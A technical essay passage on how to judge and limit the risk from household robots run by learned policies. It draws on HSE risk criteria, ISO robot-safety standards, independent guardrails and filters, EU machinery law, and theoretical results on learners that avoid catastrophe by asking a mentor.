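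A fleet of robots can stay within the limit on individual risk and still exceed the one on societal risk. Suppose 10,000 households of four each have a robot, all the robots get one software update a year, and each update has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a fault that would kill 2,000 people before anyone stopped it. The average resident's yearly risk of death from such a fault is then 1 in 20,000, half the ceiling for the public. But the yearly chance of at least 50 deaths is 1 in 1,000, five times HSE's limit.

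HSE wrote the criterion for a single event at a chemical site, a pipeline or a railway line, and warns that it may not suit very different risks. Deaths from a bad update would happen in separate kitchens over days or weeks. It still seems better to count them together, because they would share one cause and one responsible company.

### Imposing a risk on someone who gains nothing

The ceiling reflects the moral principle of equity, that everyone has an unconditional right to a certain level of protection. Below it, HSE mostly weighs costs against benefits, because decisions based on equity alone tend to focus on unrealistic worst cases and lead to too much spending on them.

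If the child beside the kitchen arm is a neighbour's, visiting for the afternoon, the child gets no benefit from the owner's tidy cupboards. HSE's public ceiling is for people who bear a risk "in the wider interest of society", a description that fits putting away plates poorly. HSE does list personal convenience among the benefits for which people tolerate risks, but here only the owner gets that convenience.

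To measure how much this difference matters, the American engineer Chauncey Starr used accident statistics to infer which risks people accept per hour of exposure. In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), he estimated that, for similar benefits, the public accepts voluntary risks about a thousand times as great as involuntary ones. If the owner knowingly accepts a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000, the visiting child's limit under Starr's ratio would be about 1 in 10 million. HSE's ceilings for workers and the public differ by only a factor of ten. Starr also found that acceptable risk rose steeply with benefit. Taken literally, this means no risk would be acceptable for someone who gains nothing.

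But what people put up with is poor evidence of what they would agree to. Those who lived beside a dangerous factory may not have known the risk, or may have been unable to afford to move. Starr's method would count their exposure as acceptance.

In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), the Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposes that everyone has a right not to be put at risk by other people, though other considerations can override it. If nothing could override it, nobody would be allowed to drive a car. Drivers may endanger one another because each gets the same permission in return and all are better off for it. Hansson generalises from this that exposing someone to a risk is acceptable only if the exposure is part of an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage.

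The visiting child might benefit from such a system even if this robot does nothing for the child, for example if similar robots look after the child's grandparents. If only wealthy families own robots, while visitors and cleaners share the danger, Hansson's condition fails even at a risk of one in a million. The condition is hard to apply because someone has to decide how large the system is. If it includes the whole economy, almost any risk works to almost everyone's advantage, but if it includes only kitchen robots, a single bystander who will never use one is enough to rule out the risk.

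The expected-benefit view ignores whether the person at risk is also the person who gains. At HSE's valuation, a yearly risk of 1 in 100,000 to the child counts as a £10 cost. A robot worth £11 a year to its owner, after all other costs, would pass, and nobody would owe the child's family anything. Defenders can reply that following this rule across thousands of activities leaves most people better off. Electricity, in HSE's example, carries a yearly risk of death of around one in a million but saves many more lives through light, heat and medical equipment. This reply works when each person's gains and losses even out over a lifetime. They may not for a child who spends every afternoon in a house with a robot but has none at home.

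Hansson's condition seems to explain best what is wrong with that arrangement, but it doesn't set a numerical limit. HSE's ceiling does, but it is based on the risk that workers in dangerous trades once faced, divided by ten for everyone else. A regulator could use both, first asking whether the people at risk share in the benefits and then applying the ceiling.

### Irreversibility and the value of waiting

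Many people feel that irreversible harm calls for more caution than its probability and severity alone justify. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made this intuition precise in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). They considered land that a developer could build on but never restore. If people will later learn more about what the land is worth, building now gives up the chance to act on that knowledge. That chance has value even to someone who cares only about average outcomes. Arrow and Fisher called this value quasi-option value.

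For example, a hypothetical new household robot is equally likely to save 30 lives a year by preventing falls or to kill 20 people a year by causing accidents. On average, it would save five lives a year. A year of study would reveal which effect it has.

- If the maker releases the robot now and can't withdraw it for ten years, the expected saving is 10 × 5 = 50 lives.
- If the maker waits a year and releases only a robot that proves safe, the expected saving is ½ × 30 × 9 = 135 lives.
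- If the maker releases it now, learns the same facts from use, and withdraws a dangerous robot after a year, the expected saving is 5 + 135 = 140 lives.

Waiting is far better than a release that nobody can undo, but slightly worse than one that the maker can reverse. Deaths are equally irreversible in all three cases, so the difference comes from whether the decision can be reversed. Arrow and Fisher's argument therefore doesn't justify an extra penalty for death itself, which the calculation already counts in full. It applies where robots would be hard to withdraw, for instance because a care home has dismissed its night staff or a manufacturer cannot disable machines it has sold. It also assumes that waiting brings information, but keeping a robot in a warehouse provides very little information about how it behaves around children.

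Delay can also lead to deaths. If the invented robot is the good kind, waiting a year allows 30 fatal falls that it would have prevented, and those deaths are irreversible too. *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* makes a similar argument for nuclear power. One reactor at Hinkley Point C could avoid up to 4.8 million tonnes of carbon emissions a year, and burning gas also harms health. Regulators can't take these benefits into account in individual decisions, so the review recommends that the government consider them when it defines tolerable risk.

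Caution can even harm the people it is meant to protect. In *A new path for nuclear*, Liversedge describes workers at Hinkley Point C who grind concrete to a very smooth finish, even in underground areas where this is not critical. The grinding exposes them to silica dust, noise and vibration.

How much this reply helps a robot maker depends on what the robot does. A machine that lifts frail people out of bed may well save lives, so its maker can fairly count the harm caused by delay. If an arm only stacks plates, its owners lose some free time when it arrives a year late.

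### Why the standard is not zero, and where bans apply

HSE rejects zero risk as a standard because every available choice carries some risk. Someone who stays at home to avoid traffic can still die in a house fire. HSE tells its own staff that harm will sometimes occur even when an employer has reduced a risk as far as the law requires, which it calls "an uncomfortable thought for many people". The only way to remove an activity's risk entirely is to stop the activity, and people then do something else that has its own risks.

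Britain bans some activities outright, though HSE describes such cases as rare. One reason for a ban is that the risk is very high and no control measure can be relied on in practice. Regulations of 1967 prohibited 2-naphthylamine, a potent carcinogen that vaporises easily, for this reason. The other reason is public concern that no reassurance can settle. Employers may not give anyone under 18 certain jobs in lead smelting or battery manufacture, however good the ventilation. Concern for the young can also lead to strict controls short of a ban. After four young people died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay in 1993, the government introduced licences for companies that run adventure activities, although few deaths had been recorded.

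A learned policy with nothing to limit its movements could meet the first ground if nobody can name a control that would reliably keep it from striking a child. But the precedents suggest a narrow ban. Lead glazes once poisoned many pottery workers. Safer glazes solved the problem, and once they had become accepted good practice, Britain made them compulsory. The equivalent for kitchens would be to ban robot arms heavy and fast enough to kill, unless something other than the learned policy can stop them.

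## Factory robots and the separately rated stop

An industrial robot can kill a worker, so engineers put a fence around the arm or fit a separate system that stops it or limits its speed or force. They estimate how often that system will fail, rather than proving that the robot's program contains no mistakes. This suits learned policies, because a fence works equally well however the arm learned its movements. But a fence or a stop prevents only the harms its designers had in mind, and a robot in a kitchen can cause many others.

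### Fences, stops, distances and forces

The oldest method is a fence with a switch that stops the arm when somebody opens the gate. Where a fence would get in the way, a light beam or a laser scanner can detect a person and trigger a protective stop. Standing still is a safe state for an arm bolted to the floor, but a robot on two legs may fall over if it loses power.

Speed and separation monitoring lets people and robots share a floor without a fence, as long as the robot can always stop before a person reaches it. The required distance is the sum of how far the person walks while the robot reacts and brakes, how far the robot moves while it reacts, its braking distance, and allowances for an outstretched arm and for measurement error. In an example from Yang and colleagues, a person walks at 1.6 metres per second towards a robot moving at 1 metre per second. The robot takes 0.2 seconds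 to react and 0.5 seconds to brake, over a distance of 0.25 metres, and the allowances total 0.33 metres:

1.6 × 0.7 + 1.0 × 0.2 + 0.25 + 0.33 = 1.90 metres.

Each extra tenth of a second of reaction time adds 0.26 metres to the required distance. That distance grows to 2.86 metres if the brakes weaken, the reaction slows by 0.06 seconds and the sensors become slightly less accurate. A robot that still used the original figure would let people come almost a metre too close. If the room allows only 1.5 metres, the robot in the example has to slow to about 0.7 metres per second. In the kitchen, the child on the stool is inside all of these distances, so the arm would have to stay still until the child left.

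The remaining method permits contact but limits its force. ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for robots that work beside people, set maximum forces and pressures for each region of the body. Yang and colleagues show how a force limit becomes a speed limit:

v = F ÷ √(k × μ),

where F is the permitted force, k is the stiffness of the body part, and μ combines the moving masses of the robot and the body part. Take illustrative values for a blow to an adult's chest: a limit of 280 newtons, a stiffness of 25,000 newtons per metre and a combined mass of 8 kilograms. The arm may then move at about 0.63 metres per second. Padding lowers the stiffness and so permits a higher speed. The formula gives only a first estimate, and the maker still has to measure contact forces on the real robot.

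The pressure limits are based on measurements of when pressure begins to hurt healthy adults, which is well short of permanent injury. An arm that stays within them is therefore very unlikely to break a bone, whatever its policy commands. This is close to the position that no chance of maiming is tolerable, applied to the robot's body instead of its software. But the limits were meant for adult workers, so they can't be assumed to protect a small child's skull.

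ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, now combines these methods. According to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025), the revision took nearly eight years. It incorporates ISO/TS 15066, adds cybersecurity requirements, and sorts robots into new classes with their own safety requirements and test methods. It also specifies what each safety function must achieve, which the 2011 edition often left implied. One part of the standard covers the robot, and the other covers the finished installation, including any tool the arm holds. The standard applies only in industrial settings, so a maker of kitchen robots could use its methods but could not claim to comply with it.

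### From risk assessment to a performance level

ISO 13849 sets out how reliably a safety function must work when it is needed. *Functional safety of machine controls*, a guide from DGUV, the German accident insurers' association, applies the standard to electrical, hydraulic, pneumatic and programmable controls.

The designer starts with the injury that could occur if the safety function were missing. Certifico reproduces the standard's risk graph, which asks three questions:

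- Would the injury be slight and normally reversible, or serious, meaning "normally irreversible injury or death"?
- Are people near the hazard seldom and briefly, or often or for long periods?
- Could the person avoid the harm under some conditions, or scarcely at all?

The answers lead to a required performance level, from a to e. Each level corresponds to a range of dangerous failures per hour. The last column of the table applies that range to the example fleet of 10,000 robots, which together run 2 × 10⁷ hours a year.

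| Level | When the risk graph requires it | Dangerous failures of the safety function per hour | Expected failures a year in the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | Slight injury, rare exposure, avoidable | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 200 to 2,000 |
| b | Slight injury, and either frequent exposure or little chance of avoiding it | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 60 to 200 |
| c | Slight injury, frequent exposure and little chance of avoiding it; or serious injury, rare exposure, avoidable | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 20 to 60 |
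| d | Serious injury, and either frequent exposure or little chance of avoiding it | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 2 to 20 |
| e | Serious injury, frequent exposure and little chance of avoiding it | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 0.2 to 2 |

Performance level d, or PL d, is the usual grade for industrial robots. It fits a technician who seldom enters the robot's cell but could not dodge the arm, or a worker who stands beside a slow arm all day and could step back. The child in the kitchen is often near the arm and may not know to move away, so on this graph a stop that protects the child would need level e.

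Unlike the airliner scale, the graph divides severity by whether the harm is reversible. It makes no further distinction, so a lost fingertip, a death and an accident that kills several people all lead to the same required level.

The standard also lets a designer drop one level if they can show that the hazardous event is unlikely. An engineer may be able to show this for a hand-written program that repeats one movement. The maker of a learned policy would have to show how rarely the policy makes a dangerous movement, which nobody can yet do well. Using an unproven policy to justify a weaker stop would be circular.

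Engineers check the level of a finished design much as they check an airliner's systems. They use component failure rates for the hardware, with credit for duplicate channels and self-tests, and rely on a disciplined development process for the software. That process is manageable because the software is small. It may only need to compare a measured distance with a required one and cut the power if the measured distance is too short.

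### What PL d measures

In *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*, heise online reported that the robot's new safety controller has functions that meet PL d, and gave the corresponding band as 0.00001 to 0.0001 percent per hour. This means that a particular safety function, such as the emergency stop, should lose its ability to work less than once in a million hours. A buyer could easily mistake this for the rate at which the robot will injure people, but the function can fail when nobody is nearby or the robot is doing nothing dangerous.

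The figure is also a theoretical probability, not a count of observed failures. In *Probabilities in Safety of Machinery*, Bornemann, Froese and colleagues point out that ISO 13849 deals with hypothetical events and avoids presenting their probabilities as frequencies. They argue that design engineers would find frequencies easier to understand because they could compare them with accident statistics.

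Factories can tolerate PL d because a failure of the safety function injures someone only if the robot also makes a dangerous movement with a person in its path. If every such failure caused a death, the upper end of PL d would be 20 times the rate of 5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour that matches HSE's ceiling for a member of the public who spends 2,000 hours a year near a robot.

Suppose that an arm's controller issues an unsafe command once in 100 hours. Its protective stop fails dangerously once in a million hours, and a technician tests it every 1,000 hours, so the chance that it is out of action at any moment is at most 1 in 1,000. Somebody is within reach for 2% of the time, and gets clear half the time. Multiplying these gives

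0.01 × 0.001 × 0.02 × 0.5 = 10⁻⁷ injuries per hour,

a tenth of the stop's own failure rate.

The calculation is correct only if each factor is the probability given all the others. The 2% is an average over the whole working day, but the factor should be how often somebody is within reach when the arm makes an unsafe movement. A policy trained on demonstrations at an empty bench may make unsafe movements mainly when a person leans into the camera's view. The stop may also depend on the same camera as the policy, so the poor light that led to the policy's error could also make the stop miss a crouching child. The table shows how much these two dependencies could change the result.

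| Assumption | Unsafe commands per hour | Stop does not act | Person within reach | Person cannot get clear | Injuries per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All factors independent | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.5 | 10⁻⁷ |
| Policy errs mostly near people | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Stop also shares the policy's camera | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.25 × 10⁻⁴ |

The last rate is 1,250 times the first. At that rate, a robot that runs for 2,000 hours a year would injure somebody about once every four years, even if none of its parts were broken. A detector that overlooks a crouching child has no faulty component, so a calculation based on component failures would miss the problem. Engineers have to look for these weaknesses by working through situations, such as a child behind a stool at dusk.

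Yang and colleagues accept multiplication for early risk screening, provided the terms are conditional probabilities. They warn against multiplying ranks from a risk assessment, such as "3 for severity, 2 for exposure", because the product is not a probability. Their example of a shared fault is a mobile robot whose camera mount shifts after a knock. The robot then overestimates its distance from an obstacle and plans a path that passes too close. If the collision monitor uses the same position estimate, it approves the path. A proximity sensor on a different mount could still stop the robot in time, if it covers that area and reacts fast enough.

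### Barriers that do not depend on the policy

The argument for a fence still holds when a learned policy replaces a hand-written program, because that argument doesn't depend on the program. But a policy may require the stop to act far more often than a program that repeats one tested movement. The installer of a factory robot also knows which tool the robot will hold and how it will use it, whereas a household robot may pick up anything it finds in a drawer.

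Yang and colleagues propose that designers list every hazard rated intolerable in the risk assessment and check whether each has a "policy-independent safety barrier", meaning one that works without relying on the learned policy. The barrier can be a safety-rated stop, a mechanical limit, an independently enforced cap on speed or force, or a separately evaluated safety filter. If a kitchen robot has ten such hazards and seven have a barrier, its coverage is 70%.

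This percentage is mainly useful when the maker changes the policy. After a software update, most of the safety evidence still holds for the seven hazards with barriers, but the update may invalidate the evidence for the other three, and the maker has to produce it again. The percentage would be valuable for a fleet in which one bad update reaches 10,000 kitchens. According to the paper, it does not measure the remaining risk, and a barrier is only as dependable as its sensors, timing and wiring.

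A safety filter can be less disruptive than a stop, because it changes a dangerous command as little as possible and lets the robot carry on. One common kind uses a control barrier function, a formula that is positive when the robot is in a safe state and reaches zero at the edge. For an arm near a person who is standing still, the formula could be the distance between them minus 0.3 metres. The filter then limits the approach speed to, say, twice that value per second:

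- At 0.8 metres from the person, the arm may approach at up to 1 metre per second.
- At 0.4 metres, it may approach at up to 0.2 metres per second.
- At 0.3 metres, it may not come any closer.

If the policy commands 0.6 metres per second at a distance of 0.4 metres, the filter passes on 0.2 metres per second. The calculation is the same in situations that were absent from the policy's training. If the measured distance is right, the motors respond as expected and the person stands still, the arm never crosses the 0.3-metre line. This guarantee depends on those three conditions rather than on the policy's training, so an engineer has to check each of them. In homes, the distance measurement is likely to be the least reliable, since a camera has to find a child among chairs and shopping bags.

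### Harm that a speed limit cannot detect

A robot can pour boiling water over a child's hand while moving slowly, touching nobody and keeping every joint within its limits. No stop, distance rule or force limit described so far would prevent this. When a robot hands someone a knife, the contact limits are more relevant because they include pressure, which is force divided by area. A blade's edge is so thin that even a gentle push of 10 newtons produces enormous pressure. But a force sensor measures only the 10 newtons, so the safety system also needs input identifying the object in the gripper as a knife and specifying which way it points.

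In factories, the installer supplies that information once, when choosing the tool. A general-purpose robot must work it out each time. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World*, use the knife to argue that no single safety mechanism is enough for robots built on large pretrained models. A physical filter cannot detect that the handover is dangerous, and a language model that can detect it is too slow and unreliable to prevent a collision. Training the robot's own model to be careful makes dangerous proposals rarer, but does not stop the remaining ones from reaching the motors.

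They propose guardrails outside the model that every command has to pass through. A decision gate examines plans before the robot acts. It can reject a plan, such as handing a knife to a toddler, and then request a new one or ask the user what they meant. An action gate examines motor commands and enforces limits on distance, speed and force. The gates should share no parameters or training objectives with the robot's model, so that engineers can test and update them separately.

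The two gates also need to work together. In one of the paper's examples, a robot is carrying a hot pan to the counter when a child runs towards its path. A decision gate with a simple rule against hot objects near children would freeze the robot with the pan in its grip, which is not obviously the safe choice. Kim and colleagues would instead have a separate monitor mark out a zone around the child that the robot must not enter, and make it larger because the pan can burn. The decision gate would let the robot continue as long as the action gate could keep it out of that zone. The action gate would then increase the clearance, for example from 0.3 metres to 1 metre, slow the arm and steer it to a more distant part of the counter.

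The case for a barrier outside the model seems strong, because it uses the same reasoning as the case for the fence. The claim that guardrails have to be modular has weaker support. Kim and colleagues offer examples rather than experiments, and they give no failure rates for robots with or without such guardrails.

They also acknowledge a more serious difficulty, which is that the decision gate may make the same mistakes as the policy it checks. Recognising a dangerous handover takes broad knowledge of the world, so the gate will probably be a large pretrained model too, and such models often share training data and design choices even when they come from different companies. Such a gate may be much better than none, but nobody can calculate a performance level for it from the failure rates of its parts. The robot then has a well-understood stop for collisions and a much less certain check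 against scalds and cuts, which can be as permanent as collision injuries.

Makers can sometimes avoid the problem by changing the objects instead of the software. A kettle with a locking lid cannot spill onto a child, and a thermostat can keep the water below scalding temperature. A robot whose gripper cannot hold a knife cannot hand one over. These are physical barriers, like a fence, and they work even if the software gets everything about the scene wrong. They also make the robot less useful, and someone has to anticipate each hazard.

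### A filter that is itself learned

A different approach is to train the filter as well as the policy. *TAIL-Safe* (Ahmed and Begum, 2026) does this for robots that learn from demonstrations. It defines "safety" as completing the task as learned, so its results concern dropped or missed objects, not injured people. But a maker could train a filter against injuries in much the same way.

The filter scores each situation on three criteria:

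- Visibility: the target object is within the camera's view.
- Recognisability: the scene resembles those in the demonstrations.
- Graspability: the gripper is well placed to take hold of the object.

A small network combines the scores and changes their weights during the task, because the gripper has to block the camera's view when it closes on the object. A second network predicts the lowest combined score the robot will reach in the rest of the task if it takes the proposed action. If the prediction is zero or higher, the robot takes the action unchanged. If it is negative, the filter adjusts the action in up to ten small steps, each in the direction that raises the prediction fastest.

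Training the second network required examples of failure, which are risky to collect on a real robot. The researchers therefore built a visual copy of the workspace from 100 photographs in about 20 minutes. They ran the policy in this copy about 500 times per task, moving objects and adding random errors, and about 40% of the runs failed.

They then tested a robot arm on two tasks, picking a particular sweet from a cluttered table and moving an object into a bowl. They shifted objects by up to 5 centimetres and turned them by up to 30 degrees. They ran each task 200 times in simulation and 50 times on a real arm with the filter, and again without it. The policy succeeded in 20–25% of runs without the filter and in every run with it. Two of the rates without the filter cannot be exact, since 25.0% of 50 runs and 23.3% of 200 are not whole numbers, but an error of that size would hardly affect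 the comparison.

This is a large improvement in reliability at the task, but it is much weaker evidence about rare harm, because 50 real runs are far too few to measure it. Other results in the paper point to errors that the runs did not expose. On separate data, the filter had a 0.84% rate of judging unsafe states safe. The visual copy also predicted success for 8% of the grasps that failed in reality. Ahmed and Begum describe their guarantees as "empirical rather than formal" and say the guarantees hold only as far as conditions match the training data.

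The filter is also less independent than a fence. It calculates recognisability from the policy's own vision network, so an error there could mislead both. Its predictions also became unreliable when objects moved beyond the range used in training, which is when the policy most needs correcting. This kind of correlation between failures made the last row of the injury table much worse than the first.

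Such correlations can be strong. In one of the paper's comparisons, the researchers trained five versions of the policy from different random starting points and treated disagreement among them as a warning. Disagreement was hardly better than chance at identifying unsafe states, because the five versions tended to agree on the same wrong action when the policy went wrong. Another learned filter detected unsafe states well, but its corrections worked only 6.9% of the time, so a robot maker would need to test detection and correction separately.

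A learned filter could be worth adding because it can catch problems that a speed limit cannot. It should not replace a barrier that fails for different reasons. A maker who uses both could count the filter as making unsafe movements rarer and leave the stop's rating unchanged.

### Self-evolving behaviour in European law

From 20 January 2027, the European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), will treat learned safety functions more strictly than learned policies. According to Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026), delays to the separate AI Act do not change that date, but ISO 25785-1, the planned standard for walking robots, had not yet appeared in September.

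The regulation defines a safety function as one that serves a protective measure and whose failure could increase the risk. Makers of most machines can assess their own compliance, but a European Parliament summary lists six categories that an independent body must assess. Two of them concern machine learning: safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that ensure safety functions, and machinery with such systems built in.

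Under these rules, the need for an independent assessment depends on which part of the robot protects people. If a learned policy moves the arm and a conventional scanner stops it, neither category seems to apply. If the scanner relies on a learned person detector, or a filter like TAIL-Safe protects people from injury, the maker may need an assessment. If the maker fits no separate barrier and argues that the policy itself avoids people, the whole policy is arguably a safety function. The rules therefore give makers a reason to keep a simple stop, which is probably good, but they also mean that an independent body may never examine the policy.

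The regulation's list of definitions does not include "self-evolving". Intertek (2025), a testing company, describes considerable debate over the term and believes it covers far more than many engineers would assume. It could be read narrowly, as applying only to systems that keep learning after sale, or broadly, as also covering networks that stopped changing once trained. The narrow reading would exempt most person detectors on sale, even though a frozen network can also fail to detect a child.

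The regulation might also not cover household robots at all, because it excludes household appliances for domestic use that come under the EU's laws on low-voltage or radio equipment. It is not yet clear whether a robot arm that puts away plates is such an appliance.

The European Commission can add categories to the list. When it judges how serious a risk is, it must consider how reversible the harm would be, how many people it could affect and whether they could avoid it. Uncertainty about how to assess the risks of a new technology is one of the grounds for requiring independent assessment. Home robots run by learned policies appear to meet these criteria, so the Commission could require an assessment of the whole robot, including its policy.

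ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in 2024 by ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission, gives assessors technical guidance, but it is informative, so nobody can certify a robot against it. ISO's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), the report's catalogue entry, distinguishes AI inside a safety function from conventional safety functions that guard AI-controlled equipment. It also covers the use of AI to design safety functions. A fenced robot with a learned policy is AI-controlled equipment guarded by a conventional safety function, while a learned person detector is AI inside a safety function.

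The report does not forbid AI inside a safety function, but its introduction explains why this is hard to justify. The identical Indian edition, the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), notes that a model is wrong about important cases missing from its training data. Adding more data may not help, because common cases can make the model less accurate on rare but real ones. Thousands more hours of data on adults standing upright could make a person detector worse at noticing a child under a table.

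The report's remedies include a supervision function that keeps the system within safe limits. Mariani (2023), in *Functional Safety and AI technologies*, described another from a late draft, in which a backup built without AI takes over when a monitor detects a problem. The backup can perform the task less well or do nothing. Doing nothing works for an arm stacking plates, but not for one holding a pan of hot oil over a child.

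The report's strongest doubts are about systems that keep learning in use. Each change takes the system further from the behaviour that engineers tested, which weakens the evidence that it is safe. If a robot's person detector adapts to a family's kitchen every night, the assessor's certificate describes an earlier version of the detector.

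## What can be proved about learning when one mistake is final

Fences and stops limit what a robot can do, whatever its policy has learned. A more ambitious aim is to make the learning itself safe, so that a robot never has to kill someone to learn that a movement is lethal. Theorists have proved that no learner can guarantee this without prior knowledge or help, and that a learner with a human mentor can come close under certain assumptions. But the guarantees only limit the robot's risk relative to the mentor's, and they become very weak when it takes many numbers to describe the robot's situation.

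### Heaven or Hell

Suppose a robot must choose between two actions that nobody has tried. One brings a high reward at every later step, and the other brings a low reward forever. Plaut and colleagues call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem. For example, the robot might face two unlabelled valves in a cellar, one of which turns on the heating while the other fills the house with gas.

No learner can be sure of avoiding a fatal mistake without information about which action is fatal. Suppose a robot must turn one of two valves, and the wrong one causes a disaster. The safe valve is on the left in one house and on the right in another, and the houses are otherwise identical. Until the robot turns a valve, its experience is the same in both houses, so it makes the same choice in both, and that choice is fatal in one of them. If it tosses a coin instead, it has an even chance of disaster in each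 house. A cleverer robot would do no better, because it would lack the same information.

*A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000) contains an early version of the problem. It also suggests a more lenient way to score the learner, which counts the fatal choice as one error rather than as the loss of all future reward, because a wrong decision made with too little information deserves little blame. This is a fair way to judge the learner, but it doesn't protect the people a robot could harm.

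Any guarantee therefore needs an assumption that rules the problem out. Plaut and colleagues sort the usual ones into three groups:

- **Errors are recoverable.** Someone resets the learner regularly, or it can always get back to where it was.
- **The learner has prior knowledge.** It knows exactly which actions are catastrophic, or it knows one policy that is completely safe.
- **Help is available.** The learner can ask a mentor what to do.

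Irreversible harm rules out the first assumption. The second may hold in a factory cell, where an engineer can list the dangerous movements, but it is much less plausible in a home with kettles, knives and children.

### Learners that try everything

In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) proved how badly a learner can fare when it can't recover from errors. They studied learners that are guaranteed, in any world a computer could simulate, to eventually act as well as possible from whatever situation they are then in. Such a learner must keep trying every course of action. If it gave up on one after 100 tries, it would do badly in a world where the 101st try brings perfect rewards forever, and its experience can't rule out that world. If one course of action has a 1% chance of destroying the learner each time, the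 chance of surviving 500 tries is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%.

The theorem covers any event, not just the learner's destruction. Roughly, if no course of action in the real world brings near-perfect rewards forever, it is certain that either the event will happen or the learner will become unable to cause it. If the event is a robot arm killing a child, the arm eventually kills a child or loses the ability to do so. An arm whose motor is too weak to break a bone satisfies the theorem without killing anyone, because it never had the ability.

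The theorem is mainly an argument against trying to build robots that become optimal in every conceivable world, which robot makers do not need. It does not predict when the disaster will happen. One author recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried it, although it bothered him that he might be missing out.

### Why the total risk has to vanish

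In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut and colleagues use "catastrophe" to mean any irreparable error. At each step the learner observes a situation and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. The learner aims to survive the whole period. Its chance of doing so is the product of its chances of surviving each step, but it never observes those chances. Similarly, a driver who gets home safely can't tell whether the risk of a fatal crash was one in a thousand or one in a billion.

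The steadily improving learner described earlier, whose risk at step t is 1/(t + 1), has only a 1/(T + 1) chance of surviving T steps. That chance falls toward zero because the risks shrink so slowly that their sum grows without limit. If the risk at step t were 1/(t + 1)² instead, the sum would stay finite and the chance of survival would level off at 1/2, which still leaves even odds of a catastrophe.

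Plaut and colleagues therefore require the learner's total excess risk, not just its average, to go to zero as the period gets longer. They measure the excess as regret, which here is the mentor's chance of surviving the period minus the learner's. If the mentor would survive with probability 99.9% and the learner with probability 99.5%, the regret is 0.4 percentage points. A robot cannot take back a risk it has already run, but the total can still be smaller for a longer period because the learner knows the length in advance and is more cautious from the first step if the period is long.

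A perfect mentor is not enough to achieve this in general. Plaut and colleagues prove it with a construction, sketched here with illustrative numbers. Situations are points on a line divided into 10,000 equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other carries a risk of at most 1 in 20,000. Knowing the safe action in one section reveals nothing about the others. A learner that meets a million random situations but asks the mentor only 1,000 questions has to guess in at least 9,000 sections. It guesses wrong about 450,000 times, at an average risk of 1 in 40,000, so its chance of survival is about 1 in 77,000, while the mentor would certainly have survived.

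Any single wrong guess in this example is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The learner is doomed because it makes so many wrong guesses and each answer from the mentor helps in at most one section.

### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

Plaut and colleagues avoid this result with two assumptions. The first is that the mentor's policy is simple enough to learn in an ordinary setting, where errors do no lasting damage. This excludes a mentor whose policy consists of an ever-growing number of unrelated rules, as in the construction above. The second, local generalisation, is that knowledge carries over between similar situations. If the learner copies in one situation what the mentor did in another, the risk of catastrophe rises by at most L times the distance between the two situations, where L is a constant.

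The distance has to reflect what matters for safety. Plaut and colleagues give the example of two spots on X-rays, 3 and 3.1 millimetres wide, which probably indicate similar risks of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 millimetres, a good measure of distance would place the two spots far apart. In a kitchen, a cold kettle and one full of boiling water may look almost identical to a camera, but the robot would have to treat them as very different.

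At each step, the algorithm works as follows:

1. The learner keeps a set of candidate policies, each with a weight, and uses them to propose an action.
2. It searches its record of the mentor's answers for the most similar situation in which the mentor chose that same action. If even that one is too different, the learner asks the mentor, does what the mentor would do, and adds the answer to the record.
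3. If the situation is familiar enough, the learner takes the proposed action. It also asks occasional questions at random, and reduces the weight of candidates that disagree with the mentor.

The weights limit the number of errors, and the familiarity check limits the damage each one can do. If the learner acts alone only within a distance ε of a situation where the mentor chose the same action, then

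total excess risk ≤ L × ε × number of errors.

Over longer periods the learner makes more errors but uses a smaller ε. Plaut and colleagues choose ε so that the number of errors multiplied by ε still goes to zero as the period grows.

A useful robot must do more than avoid accidents, since a robot that never moves can do that too. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, by Plaut and colleagues, extends the result to the reward a learner earns. It redefines regret as the mentor's total reward minus the learner's when both start from the same situation. A learner that crashes at once while the mentor drives on therefore has regret close to the mentor's total reward, even if it acts as well as possible after the crash.

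The proof splits this regret into the loss from being in worse situations than the mentor would be in and the loss from taking worse actions once there. A learner that avoids catastrophe in the sense above keeps both parts small. The regret and the number of questions then grow more slowly than the number of steps, T, so the learner's average performance per step approaches the mentor's and it asks for help less and less often. Earlier guarantees of this kind assumed a finite number of situations, so that a learner could eventually ask about all of them, but a household robot never sees exactly the same kitchen twice.

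### How strong the guarantee is

The bounds on regret and on questions are both of order T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where n is how many numbers describe a situation. This is slower growth than T, but only slightly slower when n is large. The table ignores constants and logarithms. A million steps is about 28 hours of work for a robot that issues ten commands a second.

| Numbers describing a situation (n) | Bound on questions, and on regret, over a million steps | As a share of all steps | Steps needed for the share to fall to 1% |
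|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32,000 | 3% | 10⁸ |
| 2 | 100,000 | 10% | 10¹² |
| 7 | 420,000 | 42% | 10³² |
| 10 | 530,000 | 53% | 10⁴⁴ |

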